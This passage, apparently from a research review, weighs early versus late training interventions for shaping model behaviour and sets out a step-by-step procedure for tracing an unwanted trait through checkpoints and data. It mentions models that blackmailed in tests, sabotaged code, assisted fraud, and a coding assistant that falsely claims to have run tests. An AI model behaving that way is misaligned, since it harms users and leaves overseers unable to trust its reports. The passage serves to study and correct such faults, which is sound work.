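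Biderman and colleagues want researchers to predict a model's properties early in training, correct problems during the run, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Their own examples show that this is far off. Developers have no known way to work out what share of women to put in the training images so that a model draws women in each profession at a chosen rate. Matching the share in the data to the target isn't enough. Someone who intervenes early therefore often has to guess, and checking the guess takes another pretraining run. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, for a model far smaller than the leading ones.

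Late intervention is faster and lets the developer respond to faults that have already appeared. Kutasov and colleagues credit much of their progress to trying many versions of a dataset, which would be impossible if each trial required pretraining. The company Goodfire has a method that predicts, before training starts, which behaviors a preference dataset will strengthen and finds the examples responsible. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick repairs are often necessary, but object that they offer no way to prevent the next fault.

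A repair made late in training can improve a model's behavior on the test without fixing it elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. A year after the original blackmail report, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further failures in leading companies' models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

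The case for intervening early is strongest for dangerous knowledge, because fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that a developer removes late in training. The case is weaker for dispositions. Minder and colleagues' results suggest that early training can give a model values that generalize better, and that the benefit grows with scale, but their largest model had 3 billion parameters. Late training has already fixed specific faults in Claude. A small amount of conflicting data late in training can also override what a model learned earlier, so a developer who intervenes early still has to check every later stage.

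### A procedure for one unwanted trait

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes says it ran the tests when it didn't. A developer with access to its checkpoints and training data could proceed as follows.

1. **Measure the trait at every checkpoint.** Use several hundred prompts, and set some aside in a different format for the end. Record separately whether each checkpoint can run tests at all, since a base model that can't use tools will look honest for the wrong reason. If the rate jumps during SFT, that stage is the first suspect.
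2. **Swap stages.** Find a second model without the trait and fine-tune both base models on both SFT datasets, with several seeds each. If the false reports follow the SFT data, changing the base model is unlikely to be the cheapest fix. If they follow the base model, SFT may still be able to remove them.
3. **Swap teachers.** Keep the prompts and replace the responses with those of a teacher that reports its work honestly, first on all the prompts and then only on those that involve running code. If the second swap is enough, the developer has found a small set of responses to rewrite. If neither swap helps, the prompts may never raise the issue, and the developer should add some that do.
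4. **Retrain on the change.** Start with a short run, and compare it with one that makes an equally large change to random examples. Matlin and colleagues point out that the value of a change depends on the checkpoint, the rest of the data and how much training remains, so a change that works in a short run needs another test in the full one. They also warn that a successful change doesn't prove the explanation behind it.
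5. **Check for side effects.** Test the prompts set aside at the start, then related behavior, such as whether the assistant now refuses to report any results, and general coding ability. Ai2 (2026) notes that preference training can improve a model overall while weakening a safeguard in a particular context, so an average score isn't enough. Matlin and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance, so that a gain on one measure can't excuse an unacceptable loss on another. Repeat the tests after every later stage of training, including the ones that have nothing to do with honesty.
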